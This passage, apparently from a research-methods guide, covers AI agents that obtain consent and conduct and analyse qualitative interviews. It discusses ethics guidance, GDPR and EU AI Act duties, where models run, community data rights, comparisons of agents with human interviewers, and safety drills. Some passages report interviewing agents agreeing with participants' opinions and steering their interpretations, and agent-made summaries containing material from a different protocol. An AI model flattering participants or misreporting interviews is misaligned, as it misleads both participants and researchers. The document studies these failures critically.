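An agent can do part of the work of obtaining consent, and perhaps do it well. It can present the information in the participant's language, answer questions from a text the ethics committee has approved, and ask the participant to explain in their own words what will happen to their recording. It can log the reply with the version of the form the participant saw. A chatbot may well be better than a hurried research assistant at answering the same question repeatedly. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, think language models could significantly enhance consent to clinical research, though they treat the ethics as an open question.

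The University of Queensland's guide for ethics applications (UQ, 2026) advises researchers to complete their own assessment of risk and consent before using AI to refine the wording.

Assessing capacity to consent also requires human judgment. The code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) requires researchers who work with vulnerable people to ensure that those people can make an informed decision and are under no undue pressure to cooperate. An agent can flag confused answers, but it can infer little from a fluent "yes, I understand" when a participant's memory fluctuates. If a study is likely to include such people, a researcher should speak to them before the agent does.

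Pressure to take part is hard for an agent to detect because it usually comes from outside the conversation. Suppose a manager sends the interview link to all staff and says he hopes for a good response. Marta, an employee, may agree because she is worried about next month's schedule. The agent would record a valid consent, and the promise not to tell her employer would protect her much less, since the manager could ask her himself. The remedy is to change the study design and recruit through a union or professional association instead.

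An interview can also go beyond what the participant consented to. Marta agreed to talk about working while ill. If she then describes a colleague who has no work permit, she has raised a subject the consent form did not mention and revealed something about a person who never consented. The agent can follow a rule to pause, remind her that the recording is running and ask whether she wants to continue. But even if she agrees, the passage could harm the colleague, so a researcher has to decide whether it should stay in the data, preferably before an analysis agent processes the transcript.

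### What ethics committees and professional bodies ask

Guidance on these questions has multiplied since 2025. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) published one of the more detailed documents for ethics committees, the *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. The guide differs from the other guidance in legal standing as much as in content.

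| Source | Standing | AI interviewing | AI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHMRC | Questions for researchers and ethics committees in Australia | Will the AI interact with participants, and how? Who handles unexpected developments? | Has anyone validated the tool for this use? Who has the skills to assess its output? |
| University of Michigan | Part of the university's own ethics review, with new application questions since May 2026 | Describe the AI's role and risks to participants in lay language | Declare it, and explain how people will check the output and handle errors |
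| Rothschild and colleagues | Voluntary principles for survey and qualitative researchers | A separate section or consent item, with a chance to opt out where feasible | A brief notice may be enough for low-risk uses, such as transcription with human review |
| ICC/ESOMAR | Mandatory for ESOMAR members | Notify participants at the start if a "synthetic persona" collects the data | Tell the client about the AI and the extent of human oversight |

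Guidance differs most on whether a study may conceal its use of AI from participants. The University of Michigan allows researchers to conceal it if they justify doing so. Rothschild and colleagues allow researchers to disclose it afterwards if the study tests whether people can recognize an AI and the risks are minimal. The ICC/ESOMAR code's rule on synthetic personas has no such exception. However, the code defines a persona as a digital representation of a person, so a plain chatbot with no name or face might fall outside that rule, though the code's general requirement of honesty and transparency would still apply. None of this would help a team studying home-care workers, because it would have no scientific reason to hide the agent.

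Researchers in Australia first have to work out whether they need to complete the NHMRC's questionnaire. The NHMRC exempts "routine" uses, such as AI built into word processors. One passage of its guidance places data analysis with a language model between routine and non-routine, while a later passage lists data analysis among the non-routine uses that require the questionnaire. A team whose agent codes interviews should complete it.

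The questionnaire also asks how skilled team members will review AI outputs before these can affect participants. This requirement is sensible for an analysis agent, but an interviewing agent cannot meet it literally, because each question affects the participant as soon as she hears it. For an interviewing agent, researchers can accurately answer that people will review the interview guide and a set of test conversations, limit what the agent may ask, and read transcripts soon after the interviews. A committee can then judge whether these safeguards are enough for the topic.

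Ethics approval can also lapse when a study changes how it uses AI. The University of Michigan, for example, requires researchers to get the ethics board's approval before making such a change. Replacing a chatbot that asks fixed questions with one that chooses its own would clearly count. It is less clear what should happen when a provider updates the model without being asked, so a team would do well to agree on this with its committee in advance.

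### What European law requires

In the European Union, the main legal duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Marta's transcript is personal data, and what she says about her illness is health data, which the regulation protects more strictly. Deleting her name does not change this as long as the team can still work out who she is.

To process interview data, the research team needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and for health data it must also meet a condition in Article 9. A participant's agreement to be interviewed does not in itself provide that legal basis. Many universities rely on their public task and the research condition rather than on consent, partly because processing based on consent has to stop when the participant withdraws it. Participants must still give ethical consent to the interview, whichever legal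 basis the team uses.

The research team must tell each participant who is responsible for the data, why the team needs it, who will receive it, how long the team will keep it, whether it will leave the EU and what rights the participant has. If a company hosts the model, the team needs a contract that allows the company to use the data only on the team's instructions. A company that wants to train its own models on the interviews needs its own legal basis, because it would be using the data for its own purpose. A study in which an agent questions many people about their health will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks and safeguards.

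The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for researchers, who may reuse data for further research, store it for longer and refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously impair the study. But Article 89 requires them to use safeguards such as collecting as little data as possible and replacing names with codes. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so a team should check the current text before writing its privacy notice.

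Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or calling the system an "assistant" will not. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in sensitive conversations where people may become distressed, and the system must also say that it is an AI when someone asks. The duty does not cover transcription tools.

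The Act's research exemption is narrow. Article 2(6) exempts an AI system only if its developers built it specifically for scientific research and it serves no other purpose. Under Recital 25, any other AI system remains subject to the Act when researchers use it. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that a commercial product does not become exempt just because a university uses it only for research.

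For the home-care study, the team's obligations depend largely on who built the interviewer. If the team subscribes to a commercial interviewing platform, the company is the provider and must build in the notice. If the team develops an interviewer solely for research, the exemption probably applies, but the team would lose it by letting the care agency use the same system for staff appraisals. If the team builds an interviewer for one study on top of a commercial model, the Commission's guidelines do not settle whether the exemption depends on the new interviewer or the existing model. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the Act's obligations could apply to researchers in many more cases than they realize.

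This uncertainty has little practical effect in ordinary interview research, because ethics committees expect disclosure anyway and it takes only one sentence. The exemption matters mainly for studies that depend on concealment. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who build a system to test whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. Data protection law and research ethics apply even then.

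Software that infers emotions from a participant's voice raises more serious legal issues. The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Where it is legal, those who use it must tell the people exposed to it. Emotion recognition also falls under the stricter rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in the Official Journal on July 24. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date for this group as December 2, 2027. Most interview studies don't need the feature and can turn it off.

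### Choosing where the model runs

Much of what a team can promise participants depends on whose computer runs the model. Beltoft and Galke observe that the most powerful systems process requests in central data centers, often under different privacy rules from those where the researchers work. In Australia, sending interviews to such a system may count as a cross-border disclosure under the Privacy Act. To reduce the problem, the NHMRC suggests running a model on the researchers' own hardware. It also suggests using Google's NotebookLM, although NotebookLM is also a cloud service.

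A commercial model used through a personal account is different from the same model under a university contract, so there are really three options:

| Option | Control over the data | Quality | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account with a commercial service | The provider sets the terms and may keep or train on the data | Often high | Poor, since the provider can change the model at any time |
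| Commercial model under a university contract | The contract can forbid training and limit storage, but the team has to trust the provider | Usually the highest | Fair, if the team can fix a version, until the provider retires it |
| Model on the researchers' own machines | The team holds everything and has to secure it | Usually lower, and dependent on the hardware | Good, since the team can keep the exact model and rerun it |

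A personal account is unsuitable for identifiable interviews. Choosing between the other two options is harder than advocates of local models sometimes suggest. A local model keeps Marta's words away from a technology company, but a stolen laptop would expose them just as badly, and few social science departments employ anyone to maintain such a system. The quality of the analysis is also an ethical matter. If the smaller model misses her sarcasm and classifies her as a satisfied employee, the study misrepresents her even though it has protected her privacy. The difference in quality varies with the task and the language, so a team should try both kinds of model on a few practice interviews before deciding. An experiment in Copenhagen has already used a local model for interviewing.

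Local models have a clearer advantage in reproducibility. Beltoft and Galke point out that a commercial service may pass requests that seem easy to a weaker model without telling the user. A team that runs a local model and keeps its prompts and settings can repeat the coding years later if a reader questions it, though the wording may vary slightly between runs unless the settings remove the randomness.

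Splitting the work between a local model and a commercial one is often the best compromise. The local model transcribes the recordings and removes names, a researcher checks the result, and the commercial model, used under contract, receives only the passages that require it. This reduces the privacy risk but does not eliminate it. Brailas cites an estimate that fifteen demographic attributes are enough to re-identify more than 99 percent of people in a dataset, and a long interview can easily contain that many. For interviews with refugee women living in a shelter after domestic violence, he recommends avoiding AI analysis or using it with extreme caution, such as only on passages with no indirect clues to identity. He also doubts that formal consent is enough, because the women and the researchers may not understand what these systems can infer.

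The UK's Market Research Society (MRS) recommends that organizations write down which data may enter which tools and who approves difficult cases. It adds that if a use is hard to disclose, "that is usually a signal."

### When a community has a claim on the data

The discussion so far treats data as belonging to the individual who supplied it. This is inadequate when an interview contains knowledge that a whole community holds, or when the findings will describe the community as a group.

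The best-known case involved blood samples rather than interviews. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe of the Grand Canyon, who hoped for help with their high rate of diabetes. The participants signed a broad consent form that mentioned behavioral and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the samples. Each donor had signed only for themselves, but the migration research made claims about all Havasupai, including those who had given no blood.

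The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this kind of harm. Under them, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have a real say in how others use it. Data holders should be able to show how they support Indigenous peoples' self-determination, and should put those peoples' rights and wellbeing first throughout the life of the data. The principles are not law, but a research team that follows them has to ask the Indigenous people as a group, as well as individual participants.

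An elder who agrees to let an AI agent interview them about fishing grounds may have no authority to let a foreign company store the location of a sacred site. The community's governing body should therefore decide, before any interview, whether an AI may conduct it, where the model runs, which subjects the agent must avoid and who may reuse the transcripts. It should also see proposed themes early enough to object. A local model is attractive because the community itself can take control of it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of people speaking Māori and used them to build its own speech recognition rather than hand them to technology companies. It considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner.

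Ethics forms for AI do not yet fully address whether a community has authority over the data. Australia's NHMRC names collective as well as individual risk as its overarching concern, but none of its eight questions covers this authority. Australia has separate ethics guidelines for research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, which cover community agreement, so ethics committees there need to read them alongside the NHMRC questions.

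Leaders may use collective authority to silence people. A council might refuse a study of violence against women that many women want. Community approval should therefore add to individual consent and never replace it, and nobody should have to give an interview because the council agreed. When the council refuses and individuals still want to speak, no solution is fully satisfactory, but a team can find out who was consulted and whether the women have an organization of their own. It can also be hard to know whom to consult in refugee groups or small religious communities, which may have no recognized body to ask. These groups cannot always make the same claim to authority as Indigenous peoples, whose right to govern themselves is the basis of the CARE principles, but they can suffer the same harm. A team can invite several members with different positions in the group to review the plan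 before the agent asks anyone a question.

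## Interviews led by an agent and how they compare with human ones

After every answer, an interviewer decides whether the answer is enough, what to ask next and how to word it. Designers of interviewing agents disagree about how many of these decisions to leave to a language model. This choice determines how much of the interview a researcher can approve in advance.

Several small studies have compared agents with human interviewers, and others have tested agents alone with hundreds of participants. Agents reliably collect a lot of text, but it is much less clear whether they collect accounts as rich as a good human interviewer would. Few of the human interviewers in these studies were experienced, and most of the models were weaker than those available in late 2026.

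### A single agent that forms its own questions

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, built an interviewing agent from one language model, the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researcher writes a single long prompt. After each answer from the participant, the software sends the model this prompt and the whole conversation so far, and the model returns the next question. No second model plans ahead or checks the wording, so replies appear almost at once.

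The prompt has four parts. The first gives the model the role of a professor who specializes in qualitative interviewing. The second outlines the interview. For a study of how people choose their careers, the outline contains a fixed opening question and, beyond that, only instructions to ask up to about thirty questions and find out which factors lay behind the choice.

The third part contains six principles, drawn mainly from a book by the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco. The model should let participants raise the relevant topics themselves and never suggest an answer. It should ask for concrete events rather than generalizations, and try to learn how participants see the world and why. It should not presume a view or put anyone on the defensive. It should ask one question per message and stay on the subject. The last part of the prompt lists short codes for the model to send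 in place of a question, for example when the interview is over. The software recognizes the code, shows a prepared message and closes the chat.

A researcher would have to change little more than the outline to adapt this agent for the study of home-care workers. When Marta said that her manager was "very good about it," the agent might ask for an example, or ask why the manager's reaction mattered to her. Another worker might be asked the same first question but entirely different ones after it. This variation suits a study meant to discover what matters to people, but it makes the answers hard to count. A worker who never mentions weekend shifts may just not have been asked a question that would have brought them up.

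The researcher controls the topic, the opening question, the approximate length and the style, though the model may not follow the style instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel note that current models have difficulty keeping to one question per message.

### Separate agents around fixed questions

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Copenhagen that gives the model much less freedom. The researcher writes every main question, suggests probes for it and sets the maximum number of probes. Three agents do the rest, all running on the same model, OpenHermes 2.5, with different instructions. The model has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small enough to run on the researchers' own server.

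Their interview guide was about students who need academic help, and one section covers times when a student needed help but did not ask for it. The interview proceeds as follows:

1. The system asks whether the student can think of such a situation. A classification agent judges whether the reply means yes, and if it does not, the software skips the section.
2. Before each main question, the classification agent checks whether the student has already answered it.
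3. If the question needs to take account of something the student said earlier, a reformulation agent rewords it.
4. After the answer, a probing agent writes a follow-up, using the researcher's suggestions and the conversation so far. It can continue up to the limit for that question, which is four probes for why the student did not ask and one for the general question at the end.

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform based on this system. Researchers can also choose whether the reformulation agent must ask a main question word for word, may add a linking phrase before it, or may change the question itself. The last option needs care. Suppose the guide asks "How did your manager react?" and Marta has already used her ambiguous phrase. The agent might ask, "You said your manager was very good about it. What did your manager do to help?" This question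 treats her words as praise and invites her to agree.

| | Single agent (Geiecke and Jaravel) | Separate agents (Guven and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions | The researcher writes the first, and the model forms the others | The researcher writes all of them, and an agent may reword them |
| Order | The model decides | The guide decides, though an agent can skip a question |
| Probes | The model decides when and what to ask | An agent writes them, up to the researcher's limit |
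| End of the interview | The model sends a code | The guide runs out |
| Where the model runs | On the provider's computers | On the researchers' server |

An ethics committee can read almost the whole Copenhagen interview beforehand, apart from the probes, whereas with the single agent it can approve only a topic and a manner of asking. However, the Copenhagen agent cannot follow Marta very far if she raises something the researcher did not foresee. Geiecke and Jaravel also object that several agents working in turn can keep participants waiting, but the Copenhagen system needed only about three seconds per question.

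### Agents against student-level interviewers

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to an interview with either their agent or a person. Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide and chat window, and participants knew which kind they had. The two human interviewers had learned qualitative interviewing through coursework or research projects, but were not experts. The analysis covers 41 interviews, 20 by the agent and 21 by people. Gårdhus and colleagues summarize the same experiment as a pilot of their platform, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

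The agent collected about 65 percent more text per interview than human interviewers did, averaging 3,244 characters against 1,968, because it asked more than twice as many questions (31 against 14) in about the same time. Individual answers were shorter with the agent, averaging 112 characters against 150, or roughly 20 words against 27, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

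Much of the agent's advantage came from speed. The human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. Over 14 questions, the student spent about nine minutes of a half-hour interview waiting, compared with a minute and a half for the agent. Most of this delay would disappear in a spoken interview. The number of questions also reflects the guide's limit of 44, which seven of the agent's twenty interviews reached.

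Two coders rated 395 answers for specificity, or how much concrete detail each contained, on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to the human interviewers averaged 3.8 and answers to the agent 3.6, a difference that was not significant. With so few interviews, the results are compatible with a human advantage of up to 0.71 points or an agent advantage of up to 0.36, so they don't establish that the two were equal. Guven and colleagues acknowledge that a difference of half a point would matter. Almost every answer in both groups was on topic.

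The comparison slightly overstates how well the agent did because of how the researchers treated the first day's interviews. The agent repeated questions that day and in one interview produced long passages unrelated to the subject, so the researchers discarded its four interviews and revised the system. They kept the four human interviews from the same day, which contained shorter and vaguer answers than later ones. When they excluded that day, the possible human advantage in specificity rose to 0.94 points. For a team planning its own study, the results therefore show how an agent performs when it is working properly, after someone has noticed an early failure.

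### Agents against trained sociologists

In their first test of the agent's interviewing, Geiecke and Jaravel asked doctoral students in sociology to grade twenty transcripts of interviews it had conducted in August 2024. The students compared each transcript with what a human expert could have achieved with the same participant over text chat, on a scale where 3 meant an average expert and 5 the best. The average grade was 2.95, and no transcript received a 5. Two people graded each transcript, and their grades agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41.

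Because that test used an imaginary expert, they ran another in June and July 2025 with real interviewers who were experts or close to it. Four doctoral students and recent graduates interviewed people both face to face and by text chat, while AI agents interviewed others by text and by voice. The voice agent used a June 2025 version of GPT-4o. Eight doctoral students in sociology then graded the transcripts without being told who or what had conducted each interview. They gave two grades, one relative to a top expert using text chat and one relative to a top expert interviewing in person.

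| Interview | Average grade against an expert using text chat | Average grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the difference between the voice agent and the face-to-face interviewers could easily be due to chance. The low grades for human interviewers who had to type are more informative, because they suggest that chat, the medium used in Copenhagen, suits human interviewers poorly. Holding the medium constant makes an experiment fair in one sense, but a team choosing between an agent and a research assistant would not normally ask the assistant to type.

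The graders also worked from written transcripts, even for the spoken interviews, so they could judge whether a question was good but could not hear whether the agent had interrupted someone or left a long silence before asking it.

### What a voice agent does turn by turn

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conduct in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*. Fifteen students at an American university talked to a voice agent about their use of AI. The agent used a June 2025 preview of OpenAI's real-time GPT-4o and followed an outline written by the researchers. They kept the prompt simple to see what a researcher would get from the model without much tuning. Two of them then classified each of the agent's 428 turns.

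Only 21 turns, or 4.9 percent, were deepening probes. Another 27.1 percent merely acknowledged the answer, often with a phrase such as "wow, that's interesting." Participants noticed the repetition and found it hollow. Paraphrases of participants' words made up 7 percent of turns, and participants took these as a sign of listening.

Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 28.7 percent contained more than one, although the agent was prompted to ask one question at a time. Zhang and colleagues put all such turns in a separate category, even if one of the questions was a probe, so the 4.9 percent figure for probes is a minimum. They did not code human interviewers in the same way, so the study does not show how much more often a person would have probed.

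They found four kinds of breakdown:

- Information loss, in which a participant answered only the first of several questions and the rest went unanswered.
- Premature termination, in which the agent ended the interview while the participant still had more to say. This happened in one session.
- Latency, in which a long pause left the participant unsure whether the agent was still active.
- Interruption, in which the agent mistook a pause for the end of an answer and started talking.

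Other voice systems have had similar trouble. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports misheard words, confusing silences and occasional deadlocks in which the respondent and the agent each waited for the other to speak.

Interruption is particularly damaging in a qualitative interview, because people often pause just before they say something important. If Marta had paused for two seconds before she mentioned the new schedule, an agent that took the pause for the end of her answer might have thanked her and moved on. Once a session with Zhang and colleagues' agent had started, researchers could not redirect it or repair such a mistake.

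The agent also agreed with participants. When a student described companies using AI to generate data and train staff, the agent replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes." Praise for a good example can encourage a participant to continue, but if the agent endorses an opinion they are still working out, they may adopt its position.

Some of these faults will fade as models improve, and Zhang and colleagues describe their percentages as a snapshot of one model. But a newer model does not necessarily interview better. Shortly before a German study of attitudes to migration, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (*AI Conversational Interviewing*, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with a prompt they had developed for GPT-4o. The new model lost focus and asked so many probing questions that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o for the typed interviews.

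Zhang and colleagues' agent probed too little, GPT-5 probed too much, and the Copenhagen agent often continued until its limit. The amount of probing seems to depend much more on the combination of model, prompt and software than on whether the interviewer is a machine. Setting limits in the software is safer than asking for them in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking, before the agent asks each question, that it is a single question and deepens the previous answer. This takes time, though, and could make the pauses longer.

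### Why more words do not establish depth

Most studies of interviewing agents report how much participants wrote or said, because a computer can easily count it. Guven and colleagues point out that this treats length as a stand-in for depth, and that a brief phrase can carry a great deal of meaning. Marta's remark "then the new schedule came out" is six words long, and it changes the meaning of everything she said before. An interview that instead drew three hundred words from her about how supportive her manager was would be longer but worse.

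Length is an unreliable measure of richness, partly because people speak faster than they type. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared voice, text and a free choice between them in 252 interviews on Glaut, a commercial platform. Participants who spoke used 236 percent more words than those who typed, but coders assigned only 28 percent more thematic codes to what they said. The spoken interviews were somewhat richer overall but had well under half as many codes per hundred words.

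Wuttke and colleagues found a similar gap in length. They interviewed people in Germany in September and October 2025, using a real-time voice model from August 2025 for spoken interviews and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o for typed ones. Among the 571 people in their main analysis, those who spoke produced 609 words on average and those who typed produced 300, although the typed interviews lasted longer. Typed answers had longer and more complex sentences, but the answers grew noticeably shorter after about the tenth exchange, which suggests people were getting tired.

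They also classified the kinds of argument in the transcripts. Among the supporters of every party, more than half of the arguments were plain claims or judgments, and only about a tenth were anecdotes. People have ready opinions about migration, and the study had no human interviewers for comparison, so these proportions may be weak evidence about the agent. But they show that an interview can produce several hundred words with few of the concrete experiences that qualitative researchers usually want.

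*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025), published in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026, provides the best evidence on what a single follow-up question adds. In July 2024, the experiment randomly assigned about 1,800 American adults to three versions of a web survey. One group answered ordinary survey questions. In the second group, a chatbot suggested a category for each answer and asked the person to confirm it. In the third, the chatbot could ask one follow-up per question, usually for more detail. The chatbots used a specialized version of GPT-3, which was already old by then.

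On opinion questions, the requests for more detail improved the answers. Coders who did not know which group an answer came from found them more specific and more likely to include reasons. However, the added words were much like those other people were already using, so the requests may have brought in few new ideas. The average chat took six minutes instead of three, and slightly more people dropped out at the first question. Barari and colleagues say the chatbot generally recognized when an answer needed elaboration, but this seems generous, since it asked for more after at least 96 percent of answers.

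It is also unclear how much tailoring the follow-up questions matters. Geiecke and Jaravel describe a 2025 experiment in which Cuevas and colleagues compared an agent that adapted its follow-ups with one that asked everybody the same ones. Participants were more satisfied with the adaptive agent, but their answers were not richer on the researchers' measures. A generic follow-up such as "Can you give me an example?" may provide much of the benefit. Geiecke and Jaravel are more optimistic, and sociologists in their own study judged that AI interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views than open text boxes did. The two studies used different comparisons, so both results could be right.

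Automatic measures of richness don't settle the matter either. In *MimiTalk*, Liu and Yu (2025) report that their agents outperformed human interviewers in information richness and coherence. They compared 121 AI interviews with 1,271 human ones from MediaSum, a collection of broadcast interviews, and calculated both qualities from statistical patterns in the text. But broadcast hosts have little time and interview for an audience, so comparing agents with them is not a fair test against social researchers.

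A better test would be whether analysts who read only the agent's interviews reach the same understanding as analysts who read only human ones. In the home-care study, those reading the agent's interviews would need to discover that people lose shifts when they are ill. None of the larger experiments has tested this with experienced human interviewers. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews had no human-led interviews for comparison, and neither did the 450 that *InterviewPlayground* (2026) ran with five different agents.

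### Telling a machine more and explaining it less

If Marta went to work with a fever and then helped a frail client out of bed, she might find that easier to admit to a machine, which cannot look shocked. Several studies offer some support for this. Of Zhang and colleagues' 15 participants, 5 said afterwards that they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel watched or judged. One, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the agent never seemed confused or impatient. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some of those who preferred an AI interviewer said they did so because it was non-judgmental.

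Liu and Yu compared what people said in human and AI interviews that followed the same outlines. Ten researchers took part, and analysts studied the transcripts without knowing which were which. The AI interviews contained more candid remarks about academic integrity, while the human interviews better captured cultural context and emotional nuance.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. It comes from only ten researchers, and people can feel comfortable without revealing anything. Valli's participants rated themselves about equally willing to open up in speech and in typing, but an AI interviewed all of them, so this comparison cannot show whether a human interviewer would have made a difference. The only behavioral evidence from a randomized comparison seems to point the other way. In Copenhagen, five of the twenty students interviewed by the agent used a button to skip questions, 22 times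 in all, and none of those interviewed by a person did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less socially awkward, but the agent's many probes might also have bored the students.

If students skipped questions because refusing was easier, ethics committees should welcome that. A participant who answers an intrusive question only because a person is waiting has not been treated well. For the researcher, though, the same lack of social pressure may encourage some people to confess and others to say nothing.

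Social pressure also makes people explain themselves. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into the answers. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) reports a related complaint among 66 people in Brazil interviewed by a customized version of ChatGPT. More than 90 percent felt comfortable, but 27 percent thought the interview lacked depth and 29 percent found the questions generic. In Copenhagen, answers to the agent were about a quarter shorter, although that difference could be due to chance.

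The evidence that people elaborate less with an agent than with a human interviewer is not strong. Zhang and colleagues' participants gave answers of almost the same median length to the agent and to the researcher who spoke to them afterwards, though the two conversations were about different things. It is also hard to tell whether participants elaborate little because they are making less effort or because the agent rarely asks for more detail, such as an example.

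Zhang and colleagues think both effects are real and have the same cause: without a human listener, people find it easier to start talking and have less reason to continue. This explanation is plausible and fits most of the findings, but their fifteen interviews cannot prove it. It can still help researchers choose an interviewer. If they need to know whether care workers go to work with a fever, candor matters most and an agent may help. If they want to understand how going to work ill came to seem normal, they need long accounts with reasons and background, and a good human interviewer is still the safer choice.

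Participants may also be wrong to feel that an interview with an agent is private. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one participant described the conversation as "more anonymous" even though a researcher was on the video call throughout. If people speak freely because they think nobody is listening, but a team will later read their transcripts, their candor depends on a misunderstanding. The consent form has to correct that misunderstanding, even if some people then say less.

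### Which parts to delegate

The evidence best supports letting an agent ask questions that a researcher has written, then ask once or twice for an example or a reason after each answer. Barari and colleagues showed that even an old model could improve short answers in this way, and the Copenhagen agent kept people on the subject about as well as student-level interviewers. An agent used like this is a good replacement for the open text box in a survey, and a reasonable substitute for a briefly trained assistant when a study needs hundreds of short interviews on a subject unlikely to distress anyone.

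The case for letting an agent form its own main questions is weaker, though the sociologists' grades are encouraging. This approach suits early, exploratory research, when the team wants to find out which topics people raise and does not plan to compare their answers closely. An expert who has weeks to spend with twenty care workers would gain little from either kind of agent. Guven and colleagues recommend expert human interviewers wherever a project can afford them, and suspect that people's advantage in building trust may be substantial face to face.

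Participants can choose whether to speak or type. In Wuttke and colleagues' study, participants who had to speak dropped out most often, and only 56 percent of people in voice interviews had no difficulty giving their answers, compared with 79 percent in typed ones. Most people typed when given a choice, but those who chose to speak were especially positive about the interview afterwards, so removing the voice option would also be a loss.

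An agent should not be the one to confirm what an answer means. When Barari and colleagues' chatbot suggested a reason for someone's view of the economy and asked whether it was right, people said yes 96 percent of the time. Human coders who read a sample of the same kind of answers agreed with only 67 percent of its suggestions. People tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, even when the interviewer is a machine. If an agent asked Marta, "So your manager was supportive?", she might well say yes, and the team would then have what looked like her confirmation of the wrong interpretation.

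The record of the interview should not depend on the agent's judgment either. In the study by Gheyi and colleagues, participants asked the agent for a structured summary and submitted that instead of the full conversation, so nobody could check what the summaries had left out. Two of the 66 summaries contained material from a different interview protocol than the participant had reported. A team should keep the complete transcript. For voice interviews, it should also keep the recording if participants consent, because a transcript will not show every interruption.

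People also need to keep learning from one interview to the next, such as by asking later participants about schedules once Marta has mentioned them. An agent with a fixed prompt will conduct the five-hundredth interview the same way as the first, and if all five hundred take place over one weekend, nobody can improve the questions in time. A team can avoid this by running the interviews in batches. After the first twenty or so, a researcher reads every transcript, notes where the agent moved on too soon, and revises the guide before inviting anyone else, with the ethics committee's approval if the change needs it. This takes days instead of hours, but it preserves much of what distinguishes an interview study from a survey with longer answers.

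## Testing the interviewer and responding to distress

Running interviews in batches lets a team correct an interviewing agent after the first twenty, but those twenty participants are still exposed to any faults it has. One of them may also say something that requires help from a person that same day. Before inviting anyone, the team needs to test the agent and decide who will respond if a participant is in distress or danger.

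### Mock interviews and drills

In a mock interview, a colleague plays a participant and makes things difficult for the agent. For the study of home-care workers, colleagues could play:

- a man who answers in one or two words and then stops replying
- a woman who finds the questions insulting and says so
- a worker who asks the agent whether her manager is allowed to cut her shifts
- a worker who says "this job is killing me" and means only that she is tired
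- a worker who mentions, in the middle of a story about schedules, that she doesn't expect to be around by the summer

The team should write down beforehand what the agent ought to do in each case, because almost any fluent reply can look acceptable afterwards. With the silent man, for example, the agent might have to offer to stop after two unanswered questions instead of asking a third time.

Some platforms can run rehearsals automatically. Gårdhus and colleagues built one in Copenhagen with a pilot mode for trying out high-risk situations, in which the answers come from either a researcher's script or a language model playing a respondent. However, when they described the platform in 2026, it had no agent to flag such situations in real interviews, and they considered it appropriate only for highly controlled settings. They add that most earlier interviewing systems had no explicit safeguards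 for participants either.

A language model playing a participant can be too forthcoming. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients for a psychiatric interviewing agent to practice on before they tested it. Experts who interviewed GPT-5.6 Terra found that it disclosed too much in 11 of 30 interviews when it was given only a clinical case and told to play the patient. That number fell to 3 when the model worked from a detailed profile of what the patient would volunteer, reveal only if asked directly, and hold back at first. A team that rehearses with overly candid simulated participants will probably overestimate how well its agent notices trouble.

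A single successful drill proves little, because the same agent may respond differently to the same words next time. If an agent passes all *n* independent runs, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. An agent that passes 20 drills could therefore still fail about one time in seven, and a team would need about 300 passes without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 percent. Software can run 300 drills overnight, but the result applies only to disclosures similar to those in the script.

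Drills should also test people. After telling the team that drills will happen but not when, someone could send an invented disclosure through the system late on a Saturday and time how long the phone takes to ring.

### Where simulation predicted human results

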